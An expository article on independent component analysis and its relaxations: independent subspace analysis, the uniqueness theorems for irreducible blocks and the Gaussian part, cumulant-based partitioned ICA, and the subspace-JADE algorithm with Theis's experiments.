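# Independent subspace analysis, topographic ICA and other ways to relax source independence

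## What does independent component analysis assume, and how do real sources break it?

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering hidden signals, called sources, from measurements that mix them together. It is used to separate sounds in engineering, signals in recordings of brain activity, and economic shocks in econometrics. ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the value of any other. Real sources often violate this assumption. Since the late 1990s, researchers have developed models that relax part of it while still aiming to recover the sources. Independent subspace analysis allows dependence within groups of sources but not between groups. Topographic ICA places the sources on a line or grid and allows neighbours to be active together. A wider class of models lets sources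 share fluctuating variances. A newer place to try such models is artificial neural networks, which contain families of related features, such as detectors of one shape at different angles.

### Two sources, two observations

The tutorial *Independent Component Analysis* by Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) opens with the textbook case of two speakers and two microphones in a room. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distance from each speaker. If s is the vector of sources, x is the vector of observations and A is the fixed, unknown mixing matrix, then x = As, and column i of A contains the weights of source i at each microphone. The task is to find both A and s from x alone.

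Hyvärinen and Oja give the example x_1 = 2s_1 + 3s_2 and x_2 = 2s_1 + s_2, where each source is uniform between −√3 and √3, which gives it mean zero and variance one. The pairs (s_1, s_2) fill a square, and mixing turns it into a parallelogram of pairs (x_1, x_2) whose sides run along (2, 2) and (3, 1), the columns of A. The observations depend on each other. For example, if x_1 is at its maximum, 5√3, both sources must be at √3, so x_2 must be 3√3. Someone who saw only the parallelogram could read the two columns off its edges, but most distributions have no such edges and need a more general method.

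No method can recover the sources' original scale, sign or order from x alone. Doubling a source and halving its column of the mixing matrix leaves x unchanged, and so does flipping both signs or reordering the sources along with their columns. The usual convention gives every source unit variance, which fixes the scale but leaves sign and order undetermined.

### What whitening settles, and what it leaves

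The covariance matrix of x is not enough to determine A. For uncorrelated sources of unit variance, it equals AAᵀ. In the example, this gives variances of 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7, which is three numbers for the four unknown entries of A. With n sources, the covariance matrix gives n(n+1)/2 numbers for n² unknowns.

Correlations determine about half of the n² numbers in A. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the observations uncorrelated with unit variance. It replaces A with a matrix Ã that satisfies ÃÃᵀ = I, so Ã must be a rotation, with or without a reflection. That leaves n(n−1)/2 numbers unknown, which for two sources is a single angle. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but the square is tilted. The covariance matrix can't determine the tilt, because whitened data stay white under any rotation.

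If the sources are Gaussian, the data can't determine the rotation that remains unknown after whitening. The joint density of two independent Gaussian sources with unit variance depends only on s_1² + s_2², so rotating them doesn't change it. Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, showed that if the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines A up to the order, sign and scale of its columns. After whitening, the only remaining ambiguity is a signed permutation, which is a reordering with possible sign flips.

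The "at most one Gaussian" rule follows from a theorem of Darmois and Skitovich: if two weighted sums of independent variables are themselves independent, any variable with non-zero weight in both sums must be Gaussian. Suppose a rotation of the true sources also gave independent components. Each non-Gaussian source could then enter only one of them, so if at most one source is Gaussian, the rotation can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. Wang and Seigal (2024) point out in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that the rule holds only when the sources do not outnumber the observations.

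### Cumulant tensors

To find the angle, a method has to use statistics beyond the covariance, and cumulants are the most convenient ones. The cumulant tensor of order d is an array with d indices. Take the logarithm of E(exp(t_1s_1 + … + t_ns_n)), a function of the auxiliary variables t_1 to t_n, and differentiate it d times at t = 0. The entry with indices i, j, k and so on is the derivative with respect to t_i, t_j, t_k and so on. For sources with mean zero, order 2 gives the covariance matrix and order 3 gives the averages E(s_i s_j s_k). Order 4 gives the fourth-order averages minus what the covariances already account for. For uncorrelated sources of unit variance, two of its entries will come up repeatedly:

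κ_iiii = E(s_i⁴) − 3, the kurtosis of source i

κ_iijj = E(s_i² s_j²) − 1, for two different sources i and j

Independence makes these tensors diagonal. If the sources are independent, the expectation inside the logarithm is a product with one factor per source, so its logarithm is a sum of functions of one variable each. Differentiating such a sum with respect to two different variables gives zero, so every entry vanishes unless all its indices are equal. Conversely, if the tensors of every order are diagonal and the generating function is finite near zero, the sources are independent (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025, *Beyond independent component analysis*). For Gaussian sources all cumulants above order 2 are zero, which is the algebraic form of the round cloud.

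Mixing by a rotation rotates the fourth-order tensor, so one way to do ICA is to look for the rotation that makes the tensor diagonal again. JADE, a widely used algorithm from 1993, works this way.

### Why estimated components are often dependent

Nothing guarantees that such a rotation exists. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009), in *Natural Image Statistics*, give a counting argument. Independence requires E(f(s_i)g(s_j)) = E(f(s_i))E(g(s_j)) for every choice of the functions f and g, which is an endless supply of equations, while A has only n² entries to adjust. Whitening always succeeds because it has few equations to satisfy. Full independence should be attainable only when the data really did come from a linear mixture of independent sources. (This is a heuristic rather than a proof, since some of the equations might follow from others.)

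ICA does not seem to find independent components in photographs. The same book applies it to 50,000 image patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The resulting components are uncorrelated to machine precision, because the method forces them to be, but their squares are strongly correlated. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, behave similarly. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) measures E(s_i² s_j²) for the ICA components of 300-dimensional embeddings. This value would be 1 for every pair if the components were independent, but it departs from 1 by varying amounts.

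"Not independent" covers a lot of ground, though. Four kinds of dependence matter for the models to come, and they overlap.

The most familiar dependence between sources is linear correlation. If z_1 and z_2 are independent fair coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, then the sources s_1 = z_1 and s_2 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 both have unit variance, and their covariance is 1/√2, about 0.71. But s is itself a linear mixture of the coins, so x = As is too, with a different matrix. ICA will return the coins and that other matrix, and nothing in the data shows that the correlated pair was intended. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, concluded that allowing linear correlation is not very useful, and most later models keep the sources uncorrelated. *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure* (2015), however, supports allowing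 it for speech spectrograms and for the outputs of simulated complex cells (neurons of the visual cortex that respond to an edge or grating whatever its exact phase). It argues that correlations between squares make sense when positive and negative values are roughly interchangeable, as in raw sound and images, and that this symmetry is gone at higher levels of processing.

Energy correlation is the kind in the photographs. The energy of a source is its square, and two sources have correlated energies when the covariance of s_1² and s_2² is positive. They tend to be large at the same moments, in either sign. A shared scale is enough to produce this. Let s_1 = σz_1 and s_2 = σz_2, where z_1 and z_2 are independent with mean zero and unit variance, and σ is a positive random quantity independent of both. Then

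cov(s_1, s_2) = E(σ²) E(z_1) E(z_2) = 0

cov(s_1², s_2²) = E(σ⁴) E(z_1²) E(z_2²) − E(σ²)² = E(σ⁴) − E(σ²)² = var(σ²)

So the sources are uncorrelated, but their energies have positive covariance unless σ is constant. For example, if σ² is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, its mean is 1, the mean of σ⁴ is (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25, and the covariance of the energies is 0.25. If z_1 and z_2 are Gaussian, the expected energy of s_2 is about 0.87 when s_1 = 0 and about 1.50 when s_1 = 3. The expected value of s_2 is zero in both cases. In photographs, lighting can act as σ, since a brightly lit patch has stronger contrasts everywhere. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (Mesters and Zwiernik, 2022) gives stock returns with common volatility as another example.

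The energy covariance does not determine whether A is identifiable. It is 0.25 both when z is Gaussian and when z is a coin flip. With Gaussian z, the density of the pair again depends only on s_1² + s_2², so the distribution is spherical and the angle cannot be recovered, even though neither source is Gaussian any more. With coin flips, the points sit on the corners of two squares, which show the source directions.

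Dependence can also be confined to groups of sources. Suppose s_1 = √2 cos θ and s_2 = √2 sin θ are the coordinates of a point on a circle, where θ is a uniformly random angle, and a third source s_3 is independent of the pair. Within the pair, a large s_1 forces s_2 to be small, and the energy covariance is −0.5. The pair is called irreducible because no linear change of basis splits it into independent parts. Not every dependent pair is irreducible. Hyvärinen and Oja use the four equally likely points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to show that uncorrelated variables can be dependent. But rotating these points by 45 degrees gives the corners of a square, whose two coordinates are independent, so ordinary ICA can separate them.

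In the last kind of dependence, one source shifts the mean of another. Ribot and colleagues take a standard Gaussian s_1 and set s_2 = (s_1² − 1)/√2. The two are uncorrelated and both have unit variance, but s_1 completely determines s_2. For example, when s_1 = 2, s_2 is 2.12. However, s_2 does not shift the mean of s_1, because the two possible values of s_1 for any given s_2 have opposite signs and average to zero. The dependence appears in the third-order cumulant E(s_1² s_2), which is √2 instead of zero, and in the energies, which have a covariance of 4. Sources with a shared scale never shift each other's means. The condition that no source shifts the mean of any other is called pairwise mean independence, and it matters a great deal for identifiability. It can also be easier to defend than full independence. Mesters and Zwiernik give the example of a market in which demand shocks should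 not predict the average supply shock, but economic theory gives little guidance on whether they predict its variance.

### Running ICA on dependent sources anyway

An ICA program returns a matrix even when the sources are not independent. Comon's original definition allows this, since it describes ICA as a search for the linear transformation that *minimises* the dependence between components. Such a minimum can exist for almost any data, but the uniqueness theorem assumes independent sources, so it does not apply to the minimiser when the sources are dependent.

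In *Towards a general independent subspace analysis* (2006), Fabian Theis mixed an irreducible two-dimensional source with a one-dimensional source and ran three standard algorithms, FastICA, JADE and Extended Infomax, 100 times. He scored each run by the Amari error, which compares the estimated mixing matrix with the true one and ignores order, sign and scale. None of the algorithms recovered the mixing matrix in any run, but JADE and Extended Infomax did separate the one-dimensional source from the pair, and only their axes inside the pair were wrong. The experiment is small, with only three dimensions, but it shows that ICA can fail to recover the mixing matrix and still find the right subspaces.

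The three algorithms optimise different quantities. FastICA looks for directions in which the data are as far from Gaussian as possible, by a measure that the user chooses. JADE shrinks the off-diagonal entries of fourth-order cumulant matrices, and Extended Infomax maximises a likelihood under assumed source densities. If the sources are independent and the settings are sensible, all three have an optimum at the true sources, so the choice between them is mostly about speed and precision. If the sources are dependent, some dependence remains in every basis, and each criterion weights it differently. An irreducible pair has no independent axes to find. If the pair is spherical, all axes score alike, and the answer depends on sampling noise and the starting point. If it is less symmetric, a criterion may have a clear optimum, but that optimum reflects the criterion as much as the data. Theis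 warns that a decomposition that is only "as independent as possible" cannot be unique for this reason. Hyvärinen and Oja are less concerned, because the output is still a set of strongly non-Gaussian directions when the model does not hold. Those directions may be interesting to look at, although they need not correspond to the sources.

Brain recordings illustrate how far real data can be from meeting the independence assumption. Ribot and colleagues took 91,648 samples of scalp voltage from 64 electrodes, reduced them to five dimensions, whitened them and applied several methods. They then measured the off-diagonal part of the fourth-order cumulant tensor relative to the whole, where 0 means the tensor is diagonal. Whitening alone gave 0.97, FastICA 0.69 and JADE 0.54. FastICA does not optimise this measure, so its higher figure does not prove that it did worse than JADE on its own objective.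 But even 0.54, the lowest figure any method reached, is far from diagonal.

A weaker assumption is easy to find and would fit such data better, but it would leave more of the solution undetermined. If we assume only that the sources are uncorrelated, every rotation and reflection of the whitened data is an equally good answer. Assuming full independence, with at most one Gaussian source, leaves only the signed permutations, of which there are eight for two sources. Each relaxation of ICA has to be judged by how much ambiguity it leaves between these two extremes.

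## What can be recovered when only groups of sources are independent?

In an example with five sources, two dependent pairs and a single source form three mutually independent groups. The observations still follow x = As, but ordinary ICA is no longer guaranteed to find A. In *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, Cardoso (1998) proposed instead to recover the subspace spanned by each group's columns of A. In this example, the subspaces are two planes and a line. Under fairly mild conditions, the data determine these subspaces and how much of each observation comes from each of them, but in general they don't determine the axes inside the planes.

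### Subspaces instead of columns

Cardoso started from ordinary ICA, where source i adds the vector a_i s_i to the observation (a_i is column i of A). ICA's scale and sign ambiguities affect only how we split this vector into a_i and s_i. If we estimate the lines along which the sources act, rather than the columns themselves, ICA has a single answer apart from the labels on the lines. We can then generalize from lines to planes or larger subspaces.

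The general version is set out by Lahat (2012), in *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis*, a thesis that Cardoso co-supervised. Let S_i be the vector of all sources in block i, and let A_i be the matrix of their columns. The observation is a sum with one vector per block:

x = c_1 + … + c_k, where c_i = A_i S_i

For any invertible matrix Z of the right size, A_i S_i = (A_i Z⁻¹)(Z S_i). The two sides describe the block using different axes, and no amount of data can distinguish between them. But both give the same subspace and the same vector c_i.

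For example, let block 1 have the columns (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and let block 2 have the single column (1, 1, 0). If the sources in block 1 take the values 1 and 1, and the source in block 2 takes the value 2, the observation is (1, 1, 2) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 3, 2). Suppose someone knows only the subspaces. The first is the plane of points whose third coordinate is the sum of the other two, and the second is the line through the origin and (1, 1, 0). To split the observation, they find the multiple of (1, 1, 0) that leaves a point in the plane when subtracted from (3, 3, 2). Only the multiple 2 works, so they recover (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 0) exactly, without choosing axes in the plane. This operation is an oblique projection onto the plane along the line. Lahat uses such projections for the error analysis because, unlike A, they don't depend on a choice of scale or basis.

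The missing axes matter only in some applications. Lahat mentions a model of the heart as a rotating electric dipole, whose signal fills several dimensions but isn't a mixture of separate sources, so the choice of axes inside its block is a matter of convention. If a block contains two people speaking in response to each other, the axes are needed to separate their voices.

### Which groups count as blocks?

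Cardoso's paper did not prove that the subspaces are unique, and any such proof needs a rule for what counts as a block. The simplest rule gives every block the same size, but this excludes a lot of data. Five sources can't be split into blocks of two, and four sources might consist of a triple and a single. Lahat and Jutten, in *Joint Blind Source Separation of Multidimensional Components*, point out that ordinary ICA also fixes the size, by giving every source dimension one.

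Fixing the size of the groups isn't enough for uniqueness either. Four independent coin flips can be split into two independent pairs as (s_1, s_2) and (s_3, s_4) or as (s_1, s_3) and (s_2, s_4), and these pairings give different planes.

If groups can be any size and there is no other condition, the problem is trivial, because the whole vector is always a valid group, independent of an empty remainder. If the true blocks have sizes 2, 2 and 1, there are five valid answers: keep the three blocks apart, merge any two of them (three ways), or merge all three.

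In 2006 Theis proposed letting block sizes vary but forbidding blocks that could be split further. He calls a random vector Y an independent component of X if some invertible matrix A gives X = A(Y, Z), with Y independent of the remaining part Z. Y can have several dimensions, and its coordinates are linear combinations of those of X. A vector is irreducible if it has no independent component of lower dimension. An independent subspace analysis of X is an invertible linear map that turns X into independent, irreducible blocks.

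A pair of sources that lies on a circle is irreducible. If two coordinates are independent, every possible value of one can occur with every possible value of the other, so the possible points form a product of two sets, such as a rectangle or a grid. A linear change of basis turns the circle into an ellipse, which is never such a product. A pair can have dependent coordinates without being irreducible, as in the earlier example of four points whose coordinates become independent after a 45-degree turn.

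Every random vector can be decomposed into irreducible blocks, because we can keep splitting blocks until none of them splits any more. It takes a proof to show that splitting in a different order can't lead to different subspaces.

### The uniqueness theorems

The early results cover only blocks of equal size. *Uniqueness of complex and multidimensional independent component analysis* (Theis, 2004) uses Ghurye and Olkin's version of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem for random vectors. Under this theorem, if two independent vectors are both sums of the same independent blocks, with each block multiplied by a matrix, then any block whose matrix is invertible in both sums must be Gaussian. *Multidimensional independent component analysis using characteristic functions* (Theis, 2005) gives a more elementary proof for the same case.

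The 2006 theorem allows arbitrary sizes. If X has a finite covariance matrix and no Gaussian independent component, its decomposition into irreducible blocks is unique, except for

- an invertible linear map within each block, and
- swaps between blocks of the same size.

So the data also determine the sizes of the blocks, and in theory a user doesn't have to supply them, though estimating them from a finite sample is a separate problem. Theis only sketched the proof, for lack of space. Gutch and Theis (2007) also sketched a proof, in *Independent Subspace Analysis Is Unique, Given Irreducibility*. Gutch and Theis (2012) returned to the theorem in a journal article, *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, again assuming finite covariance.

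### Why a second answer is impossible

These proofs mainly use the characteristic function φ(t) = E(exp(i t·s)), which exists for every distribution and determines it. If s consists of independent blocks, φ is a product with one factor per block, so its logarithm is a sum.

The case of two single sources with unit variance already shows how this helps. Suppose that rotating them by some angle α gave another independent pair,

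y_1 = p s_1 + q s_2 and y_2 = −q s_1 + p s_2, where p = cos α and q = sin α.

Write g_1 and g_2 for the logarithms of the characteristic functions of s_1 and s_2. The logarithm for the pair (y_1, y_2) is

g_1(p t_1 − q t_2) + g_2(q t_1 + p t_2).

If y_1 and y_2 are independent, this expression is also a function of t_1 plus a function of t_2. Differentiating it once with respect to t_1 and once with respect to t_2 must then give zero:

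pq [g_2″(q t_1 + p t_2) − g_1″(p t_1 − q t_2)] = 0

Unless α is a multiple of 90 degrees, pq is not zero, so the bracket must be. But the two arguments inside it can take any pair of values, independently of each other, so g_1″ and g_2″ have to be the same constant. Only Gaussian variables have a constant second derivative here. Hence a second answer exists only if both sources are Gaussian. (The argument needs second derivatives, and finite variances provide them. It also needs logarithms, so as it stands it works only where φ is not zero. A full proof has to deal with the zeros.)

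For blocks, the numbers become matrices. Let s be the whitened sources, and let y = Qs be a second decomposition into independent irreducible blocks, with Q orthogonal. Q_ji is the part of Q that carries block i of s into block j of y. Let H_i(u) be the matrix of second derivatives of log φ for block i, and let K_i(u) = H_i(u) + I. This matrix is zero for every u if the block is Gaussian, and only then. The same differentiation as before now gives, for any two different blocks j and k of y and for every block i of s,

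Q_ji K_i(u) Q_kiᵀ = 0 for every u.

With single sources, a product of numbers is zero only if one of them is zero, but a product of matrices can be zero even when none of them is. In the example of the four coins, Q can send s_1 to one new block and s_2 to the other. The equation then requires only that the off-diagonal entry of K_i be zero, which is true because s_1 and s_2 are independent.

Irreducibility is needed here. Let M_j = Q_jiᵀ Q_ji, which measures how much of each direction in block i goes into block j of y. The equation above gives M_j K_i M_k = 0 for j ≠ k. Since Q is orthogonal, the matrices M_j add up to the identity, so summing over all k other than j gives M_j K_i = M_j K_i M_j. The right-hand side is symmetric, so M_j and K_i commute at every u.

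If M_j had two different eigenvalues, its eigenspaces would break K_i into smaller diagonal blocks at every u. Then log φ would be a sum of separate functions, and block i would split into independent parts. This is impossible because block i is irreducible, so M_j must be a multiple of the identity, λ_j I. If two of the λ_j were non-zero, M_j K_i M_k = 0 would force K_i to be zero, and block i would be Gaussian. So the whole of block i goes into a single block of y. The same argument from y back to s shows that no block of y receives more than one block of s. The blocks therefore match one to one and have the same sizes.

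Theis's own sketch instead sorts the blocks by dimension and reduces the theorem to the case of one larger and one smaller block. For that case, it uses the factorised characteristic function to show that an irreducible component as large as the larger block gets no contribution from the smaller one.

### The Gaussian part

Gaussian blocks don't fit this scheme, because a whitened Gaussian block of two or more dimensions splits into independent parts along any set of perpendicular axes. The solution is to keep all Gaussian directions together and recover only the subspace they span.

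*Uniqueness of Non-Gaussianity-Based Dimension Reduction* (Theis, Kawanabe and Müller, 2011) proves when this subspace is unique. The model is X = A(S_N, S_G), where S_G is Gaussian and independent of S_N, and the components of S_N may depend on each other in any way. Suppose the sources are one non-Gaussian variable s_1 and two independent Gaussian variables g_1 and g_2. If S_N has two dimensions, it could be (s_1, g_1) or (s_1, g_2), which span different planes. If S_N is as small as possible, it can only be s_1. In general, except when S_N is the whole vector, the two subspaces are unique exactly when S_N has the smallest possible dimension. An equivalent condition is that no change of basis inside S_N produces a Gaussian coordinate that is independent of the others.

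The independence in that condition matters. In the earlier pair with s_2 = (s_1² − 1)/√2, s_1 is Gaussian but determines s_2, so it can't move to the Gaussian part. The pair is an irreducible non-Gaussian block of size two. (Its points lie on a parabola, which is no more a product of two sets than an ellipse is.)

Theis and colleagues also tried to estimate the smallest dimension from data, using runs on purely Gaussian data to set a threshold. In simulations with seven kinds of mixture, the estimate was wrong in about 1% of the runs, always by one.

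Together with the theorem on irreducible blocks, this implies that any vector with finite covariance decomposes into irreducible non-Gaussian blocks and one Gaussian part. The decomposition is unique up to invertible maps within each block and within the Gaussian part, and swaps between blocks of equal size. Comon's rule for ordinary ICA, that at most one source is Gaussian, describes the case where every block has size one and the Gaussian part has dimension at most one.

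If the samples come in a meaningful order, even Gaussian blocks may be separable. Lahat considers sources whose covariance differs from one stretch of time to the next and uses only these covariances. A block is irreducible here if no single change of basis splits its covariance matrices in all stretches at once. Two irreducible blocks of different sizes are always identifiable. Two of the same size, with covariances R_i and R_j, are identifiable unless some fixed matrix M satisfies R_j = M R_i Mᵀ in every stretch. For blocks larger than one source, the method needs at least three stretches, because one change of basis can always make two covariance matrices diagonal, so every block would look reducible with only two.

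### Counting the ambiguity for blocks of 2, 2 and 1

For the five sources from the start of this section, A has 25 entries. If all three blocks are irreducible and non-Gaussian, each pair can still be multiplied by any invertible 2 by 2 matrix, which has four free numbers, and the single source can be rescaled, which adds one more. That makes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 free numbers, and the data determine the other 16. Lahat gives the general count as n² − Σ m_i², where m_i is the size of block i.

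If the sources inside each block are uncorrelated and have unit variance, whitening removes seven of the nine, three for each pair and one for the single source. This leaves one rotation angle in each plane. Each plane also allows a reflection and the single source allows a change of sign, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 discrete combinations. The two pairs can also trade places, which doubles the number to 16. So the valid whitened mixing matrices form 16 separate families, each with two free angles.

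Other block sizes for five sources give quite different amounts of freedom:

| Block sizes | Free numbers in A, out of 25 | Free angles after whitening, out of 10 | Separate families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0 | 3,840 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 9 | 2 | 16 |
| 3, 2 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 1 | 17 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 10 | 2 |

The 3,840 families in the top row are the signed permutations of ordinary ICA, and each contains just one matrix. The column of angles matters most for interpreting individual directions. Unknown signs and orders cause little trouble, but when an angle is free, the model gives no axis in that plane special status. A block of size m leaves m(m−1)/2 angles free, so a hundred sources leave 50 free angles when grouped in pairs and 4,950 when grouped in one block.

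### The same question with cumulants

The theorems above assume exact independence between blocks, and their proofs use the entire distribution. In *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024) study how much can be recovered from a single cumulant tensor of order d ≥ 3. They call the model partitioned ICA and assume the block sizes are known.

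If the blocks are independent, a cumulant is zero whenever its indices come from more than one block. For example, with order 3 and blocks of sizes 2, 2 and 1, the tensor has 35 distinct entries, and 26 of them must be zero. The nine that can be nonzero are κ_111, κ_112, κ_122 and κ_222 for the first pair, the corresponding four for the second pair, and κ_555. The question is which orthogonal matrices Q preserve these zeros when they act on the tensor.

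Any Q that maps blocks onto blocks of the same size, with an orthogonal matrix inside each, does. Garrote-López and Stephenson prove that no other Q does if the tensor is generic and each block Q_ij of Q is either zero or of full rank.

Their proof turns the tensor into a polynomial f(x) whose coefficients are the tensor's entries. Because of the pattern of zeros, f is a sum of polynomials, one for each block of variables, so its matrix of second derivatives is block-diagonal, and the i-th block depends only on the i-th block of variables. If Q had two non-zero blocks in the same column, two of these second-derivative blocks would have to agree after a change of basis. Since they depend on different variables, they can agree only if both are constant. From order 3 upwards, the second derivatives are polynomials without a constant term, so both blocks would be zero, which is not the case for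 a generic tensor. At order 2, the second derivatives are always constant, which also shows why the covariance matrix can't separate the blocks.

The result assumes less than Theis's theorem in one respect, because the zeros need to hold at only one order, so sources in different blocks could still be dependent in ways that appear only in cumulants of other orders. But it adds conditions that need some care.

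"Generic" means that the tensor lies outside an exceptional set, which a randomly chosen tensor would fall in with probability zero. Real distributions aren't chosen at random, though, and symmetry can easily put their tensors in that set. For instance, all third-order cumulants of the pair on a circle are zero, so order 3 is useless for it. Its fourth-order cumulants are not all zero (κ_1111 is −1.5 and κ_1122 is −0.5).

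The condition on ranks is more awkward because it concerns the unknown matrix that relates the true answer to a wrong one, so nobody can check it in the data. Garrote-López and Stephenson show with a counterexample that the condition excludes some matrices. They take two blocks of two sources and a matrix Q that exchanges s_1 + s_2 with s_3 + s_4 and flips the signs of s_1 − s_2 and s_3 − s_4. This Q mixes the two blocks, and all of its 2 by 2 blocks are singular but nonzero. It preserves the pattern for special tensors in which the third-order cumulants of each pair separate into a part along the sum and a part along the difference. Up to order 3, each pair then looks like two independent sources, and Q exchanges one source from each pair, as in the example of the four coins but in a rotated basis.

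The paper also uses computer algebra to study blocks of sizes 2 and 1 at order 3. Besides the expected matrices, it finds one more family of orthogonal matrices that can preserve the zeros, those in which the new single source has no component of the old one. Writing out the equations shows that such a matrix works only if a rotation makes the third-order cumulants of the pair diagonal. One angle would have to satisfy two equations, so this should be rare, but the paper reports from simulations that a suitable matrix exists for every generic tensor. If the equations are right, the usual block ambiguity is the only one that remains for a generic tensor in this small case, and the condition on ranks is unnecessary.

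Garrote-López and Stephenson conclude that Comon's theorem has no direct generalisation to blocks. This seems to contradict Gutch and Theis, but the two papers place different requirements on a block. Partitioned ICA requires the sources within a block to be dependent, but a rotation may still split them into independent parts, which can then be exchanged between blocks. Irreducibility rules this out by definition, and the condition on ranks rules it out by restricting Q. Partitioned ICA also allows extra assumptions about the sources within a block, and some of these, such as mean independence, can identify the axes too.

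### When the whole vector is one block

The theorems don't guarantee more than one block. If no change of basis separates the sources into independent groups, the whole vector is irreducible. The decomposition still exists and is unique in the theorem's sense, but only up to multiplication by any invertible matrix. With five sources, that matrix has 25 free entries. Theis accepts this trivial answer as a possible outcome of a model that applies to any random vector.

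Very little dependence is enough to produce it. Return to sources with a shared scale, s_i = σz_i, now in any number and with E(σ²) = 1, and let κ_i be the kurtosis of z_i. Take any two uncorrelated combinations of the sources with unit variance, y_1 with weights b_i and y_2 with weights c_i. The covariance of their energies is

cov(y_1², y_2²) = var(σ²) + E(σ⁴) Σ b_i² c_i² κ_i

If no κ_i is negative, this is at least var(σ²). So unless σ² is constant, no two such combinations are independent, and the whole vector is a single irreducible block, however many sources it has.

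Suppose σ² is 0.99 or 1.01 with equal probability. Then var(σ²) is 0.0001, and most samples would be too small to reveal it. If the z_i are clearly non-Gaussian, ordinary ICA would find the sources about as well as if they were independent. But under the definition they form one block, and the uniqueness theorem does not determine any of the axes within it. Shared lighting may make photographs a stronger case of the same kind. To get smaller blocks from such data, an analyst has to decide how much dependence between blocks to ignore, and the theorems don't specify how much is acceptable.

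## How are independent subspaces found in data?

The uniqueness theorems guarantee that a suitable random vector splits into irreducible blocks in only one way. There are two main approaches to finding that split in a finite sample. One is to search for a rotation that makes a set of cumulant matrices block diagonal. The other is to run ordinary ICA and group its outputs. The two approaches overlap a lot in practice, because a common way to make matrices block diagonal is to make them as diagonal as possible and then reorder the axes.

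### One rotation for many matrices

Suppose the data are already white, so that A is a rotation or reflection. For each pair of indices i and j, take the matrix

M_ij = E(x_i x_j xxᵀ) − E_ij − E_ijᵀ − δ_ij I

where E_ij has a 1 in row i and column j and zeros elsewhere, and δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The entry of M_ij in row k and column l is the fourth-order cumulant κ_ijkl, so these n² matrices are slices of the cumulant tensor.

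For the sources themselves, every slice is block diagonal, because a cumulant with indices from different blocks is zero. An example is the earlier pair on a circle together with an independent uniform source s_3. The (1,1) slice is diagonal, with entries −1.5, −0.5 and 0. The (1,2) slice has −0.5 in row 1, column 2 and in row 2, column 1, and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees makes the (1,2) slice diagonal but leaves the (1,1) slice no longer diagonal. No choice of axes in the plane makes both slices diagonal, but both are already block diagonal, with a block of size 2 followed by a block of size 1.

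Mixing affects all the slices in the same way. Each slice of x is a weighted sum of the source slices, rotated by A. A weighted sum of block-diagonal matrices is still block diagonal, so a single rotation restores the blocks in every slice at once. Joint block diagonalisation is the search for that rotation. For known block sizes m = (m_1, …, m_r), Theis minimises

f_m(E) = Σ_k ‖EᵀM_kE − diag_m(EᵀM_kE)‖²

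over all orthogonal matrices E, where k runs through the slices. The operation diag_m keeps the entries inside the blocks and sets the others to zero, so the cost is the sum of squares of everything outside the blocks. With exact cumulants it reaches zero at the true blocks.

When the subspace sizes are unknown, the aim is to find the partition with the most blocks that still has zero loss. But estimated cumulants contain errors, so in general only the trivial partition, which puts everything in one block, has a loss of exactly zero. The user therefore has to pick a tolerance and accept any loss below it.

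### Subspace-JADE

Theis's algorithm, subspace-JADE, runs JADE first instead of minimising f_m directly. JADE treats every block as having size one and rotates two axes at a time until the slices are as diagonal as it can make them. Subspace-JADE then permutes the axes to gather the remaining off-diagonal entries into blocks.

This shortcut relies on a conjecture by Abed-Meraim and Belouchrani, which Theis proved in part. Suppose that a rotation makes all the matrices exactly block diagonal, and that the axes inside each block are the ones that make the matrices most nearly diagonal. Theis's theorem is that this rotation is a local minimum of JADE's cost. The idea is to turn one axis from each of two different blocks towards the other by a small angle with sine ε. If a matrix has the diagonal entries a and b at those two positions, the sum of its squared diagonal entries falls by

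2(a − b)² ε² (1 − ε²)

so the matrix becomes less diagonal unless a = b. (The paper prints a² + b² in place of (a − b)² in the leading term, apparently by mistake.) The proof considers one pair of axes at a time and doesn't check turns that combine several pairs. Theis also notes that JADE's cost may have other minima. So the theorem explains why the algorithm can stop at the right subspaces, but it doesn't guarantee that it will.

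To find the block sizes, Theis averages the rotated slices into one matrix and sets every entry below a threshold θ to zero. A sorting routine then goes down the rows, swapping later nonzero entries into earlier empty positions, until the nonzero entries cluster along the diagonal. The sizes of the clusters are the estimated block sizes. As the formula stands, the average uses signed entries, so positive and negative ones can cancel and hide a link between two sources.

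Theis first tested the matrix step alone. He generated 100 random 40-by-40 matrices with blocks of sizes 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6, rotated them all by the same random matrix, and added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels, or about three times as much signal power as noise power. With θ = 0.1, the algorithm recovered all ten block sizes, and the rotation up to the expected ambiguity. The matrices did not come from data, so the test did not measure the effect of errors in estimating cumulants.

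Another test used actual samples, 10,000 of them in ten dimensions. The sources were a uniform variable, three pairs whose scatter plots formed letters, and a triple that formed a three-dimensional geometric shape, so the true sizes were 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. With θ = 0.015, the algorithm returned 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 because it split one of the letter pairs into two single sources. Rejoining them gave the right pair, so the error was in the grouping and not in the rotation. Theis reports that the result was quite sensitive to the threshold.

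He also tried five sources that included two Gaussians, one uniform variable and an irreducible pair, with 100,000 samples and θ = 0.01. Recovery was nearly perfect in 99 of 100 runs. The two Gaussian outputs had median kurtosis close to zero, which lets a user recognise the Gaussian part.

### The separation principle

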